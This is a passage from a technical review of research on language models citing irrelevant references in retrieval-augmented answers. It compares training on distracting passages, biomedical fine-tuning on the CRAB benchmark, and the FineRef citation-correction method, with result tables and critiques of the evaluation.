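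The training helped less with passages on the same topic. Compared with training only on top search results, adding low-ranked and random passages raised average accuracy by 3.2 points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.4 points when they were low-ranked results for the same question. Low-ranked results are more like the references that cause entity overlap errors, although some of them may have contained the answer.

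Amiraz and colleagues trained models on more difficult examples. They took 800 real search questions from the Natural Questions collection and gave each one five passages. Half of the examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones available, and the other half had five distracting passages. For comparison, they trained other models on ordinary search results for the same questions. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on new questions from the same collection.

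| Training passages | Correct when no passage was relevant | Correct when a passage was relevant | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Reordered search results | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Distracting passages | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Training on distracting passages gave the best overall score, but its advantage over the other trained models came entirely from prompts with no relevant passage. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 3.4 points lower than training on reordered results. On PopQA, that gap was 3.9 points, which left it slightly behind overall. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B benefited more, with overall gains of up to 7.6 points over training on ordinary results.

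These gains may not carry over to a system that has to cite its sources. When none of the passages contains the answer, a model can only answer correctly from memory, so the training rewards it for doing that. This is useful in a quiz, but a medical assistant that must answer only from its references should say when they don't contain the answer. A model trained this way might instead answer from memory and attach an irrelevant citation.

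In principle, the training should still reduce both errors. Passages that resemble the question without answering it usually cause entity overlap errors, and examples with five irrelevant passages should discourage a model from using every passage it receives. Neither paper tests this, because both score only the answers, not the citations.

### CRAB's test of extra training

Zhong and colleagues did count citations after giving Llama 3 70B extra training, but only for CRAB's Chinese questions. They fine-tuned one version on about 2,000 synthetic biomedical questions and answers with references. They continued pretraining another version on biomedical articles, then fine-tuned it on the same examples. The citation counts below are calculated from the published scores, as for the English questions.

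| Chinese questions | Relevant cited (of 196) | Irrelevant cited (of 300) | Curation Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 145 | 78 | 73.35 |
| Fine-tuning only | 137 | 89 | 69.48 |
| Medical pretraining and fine-tuning | 147 | 71 | 75.13 |

Fine-tuning alone made the model slightly worse than Meta's own Instruct version. It cited 8 fewer relevant references and 11 more irrelevant ones. This may be because the training examples taught the model to use whatever references it received, but the paper doesn't state whether those examples included irrelevant references.

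The version with medical pretraining scored highest, but it cited only two more relevant references and seven fewer irrelevant ones than the Instruct version. These differences could easily be chance. It cited 18 fewer irrelevant references than the other version with extra training, but a single run on 100 questions can't rule out chance there either. Zhong and colleagues call the improvement significant without reporting a statistical test. They also warn against concluding that medical pretraining is necessary.

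If medical pretraining does help, it should mainly reduce entity overlap errors, because a model that knows more pharmacology is better able to tell a drug's mechanism from its uses. That knowledge seems less likely to stop a model from describing every reference in turn. The published scores combine both errors, so they can't show whether pretraining reduces one more than the other.

### Correcting citations one at a time

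The last chance to remove an irrelevant citation is after the model has written a draft, but most tools for this stage address other problems. CiteNtion adds missing citations, an entity check looks for results credited to the wrong entity, and a support check passes any sentence that matches its source, even if that source is irrelevant.

In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a draft, label each of its citations as correct or faulty, and then rewrite the answer to correct the faulty ones. A faulty citation is either a mismatch, where the cited passage doesn't support the sentence, or an irrelevance, where the passage supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the question.

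Two small models produced the training labels. The first, AlignScore, rates from 0 to 1 how well a passage supports a sentence, and a rating below a set threshold counts as a mismatch. If the citation passes, a second model (a reranker, normally used to reorder search results) classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to the question.

In the five-sentence answer about metformin, all five citations should pass the first test. The second test should then reject the sentences about the drug's history, its effect on blood sugar and the available tablet sizes. The ibuprofen claim should fail the first test, because the cited study doesn't show that 400 mg is the safest dose. FineRef should therefore be able to catch accept-all errors and entity overlap errors, whether the model reports the reference accurately or distorts it.

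GPT-4o rewrote the drafts using these labels. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it reached a minimum score for citation quality and for correctness, and beat the draft on both. After learning from these examples, the model went through a second stage of training in which it earned rewards for good drafts, for rewrites that improved on them, and for accurate labels. The reward for labels is

(number of correct labels − number of wrong labels) / number of citations

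so a model that labels four out of five citations correctly gets (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on ALCE. On the ambiguous factual questions, rewriting raised the citation F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.4 to 84.7 and the share of expected answers it included from 38.6 to 43.1 percent. The label for irrelevant citations seems to have contributed, since training a version without it lowered citation F1 from 85.2 to 82.1 and the share of expected answers from 43.4 to 39.9 percent.

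None of these numbers measures irrelevant citations, since ALCE's citation score only tests whether sources support the statements that cite them. Training has the same gap because the reward for a rewrite depends on support and correctness, so a rewrite could keep an irrelevant sentence and still earn the full reward. Only the labels cover relevance, and the model has to learn from them to remove what it has labelled as irrelevant. DeepSeek-R1's answer about COVID-19 and pregnancy shows that models don't always act on doubts about relevance.

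The relevance test may also miss some irrelevant citations. According to the paper's formula, the reranker receives the sentence and the question but not the cited passage. That is enough to detect a sentence that doesn't belong in the answer, as happens in accept-all errors. But if a relevant sentence has two citations, the reranker would give both the same result, and only the support test could distinguish them.

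Two people checked the labels for 400 test questions and found them more than 90 percent accurate for both kinds of fault. That is encouraging, but the questions were general ones answered from Wikipedia. CRAB includes many references that researchers chose because they were hard to tell from relevant ones, and a reranker might do worse on those.

Peng and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen passage in each prompt with a fluent but irrelevant one. FineRef kept its lead over two other training methods, whose answers got much worse. But the replaced passage may have contained part of the answer, so some of the decline could come from missing evidence. Counting how often each model cited the planted passage would have avoided this problem, since every such citation is a mistake, but the paper reports only the support and correctness scores.
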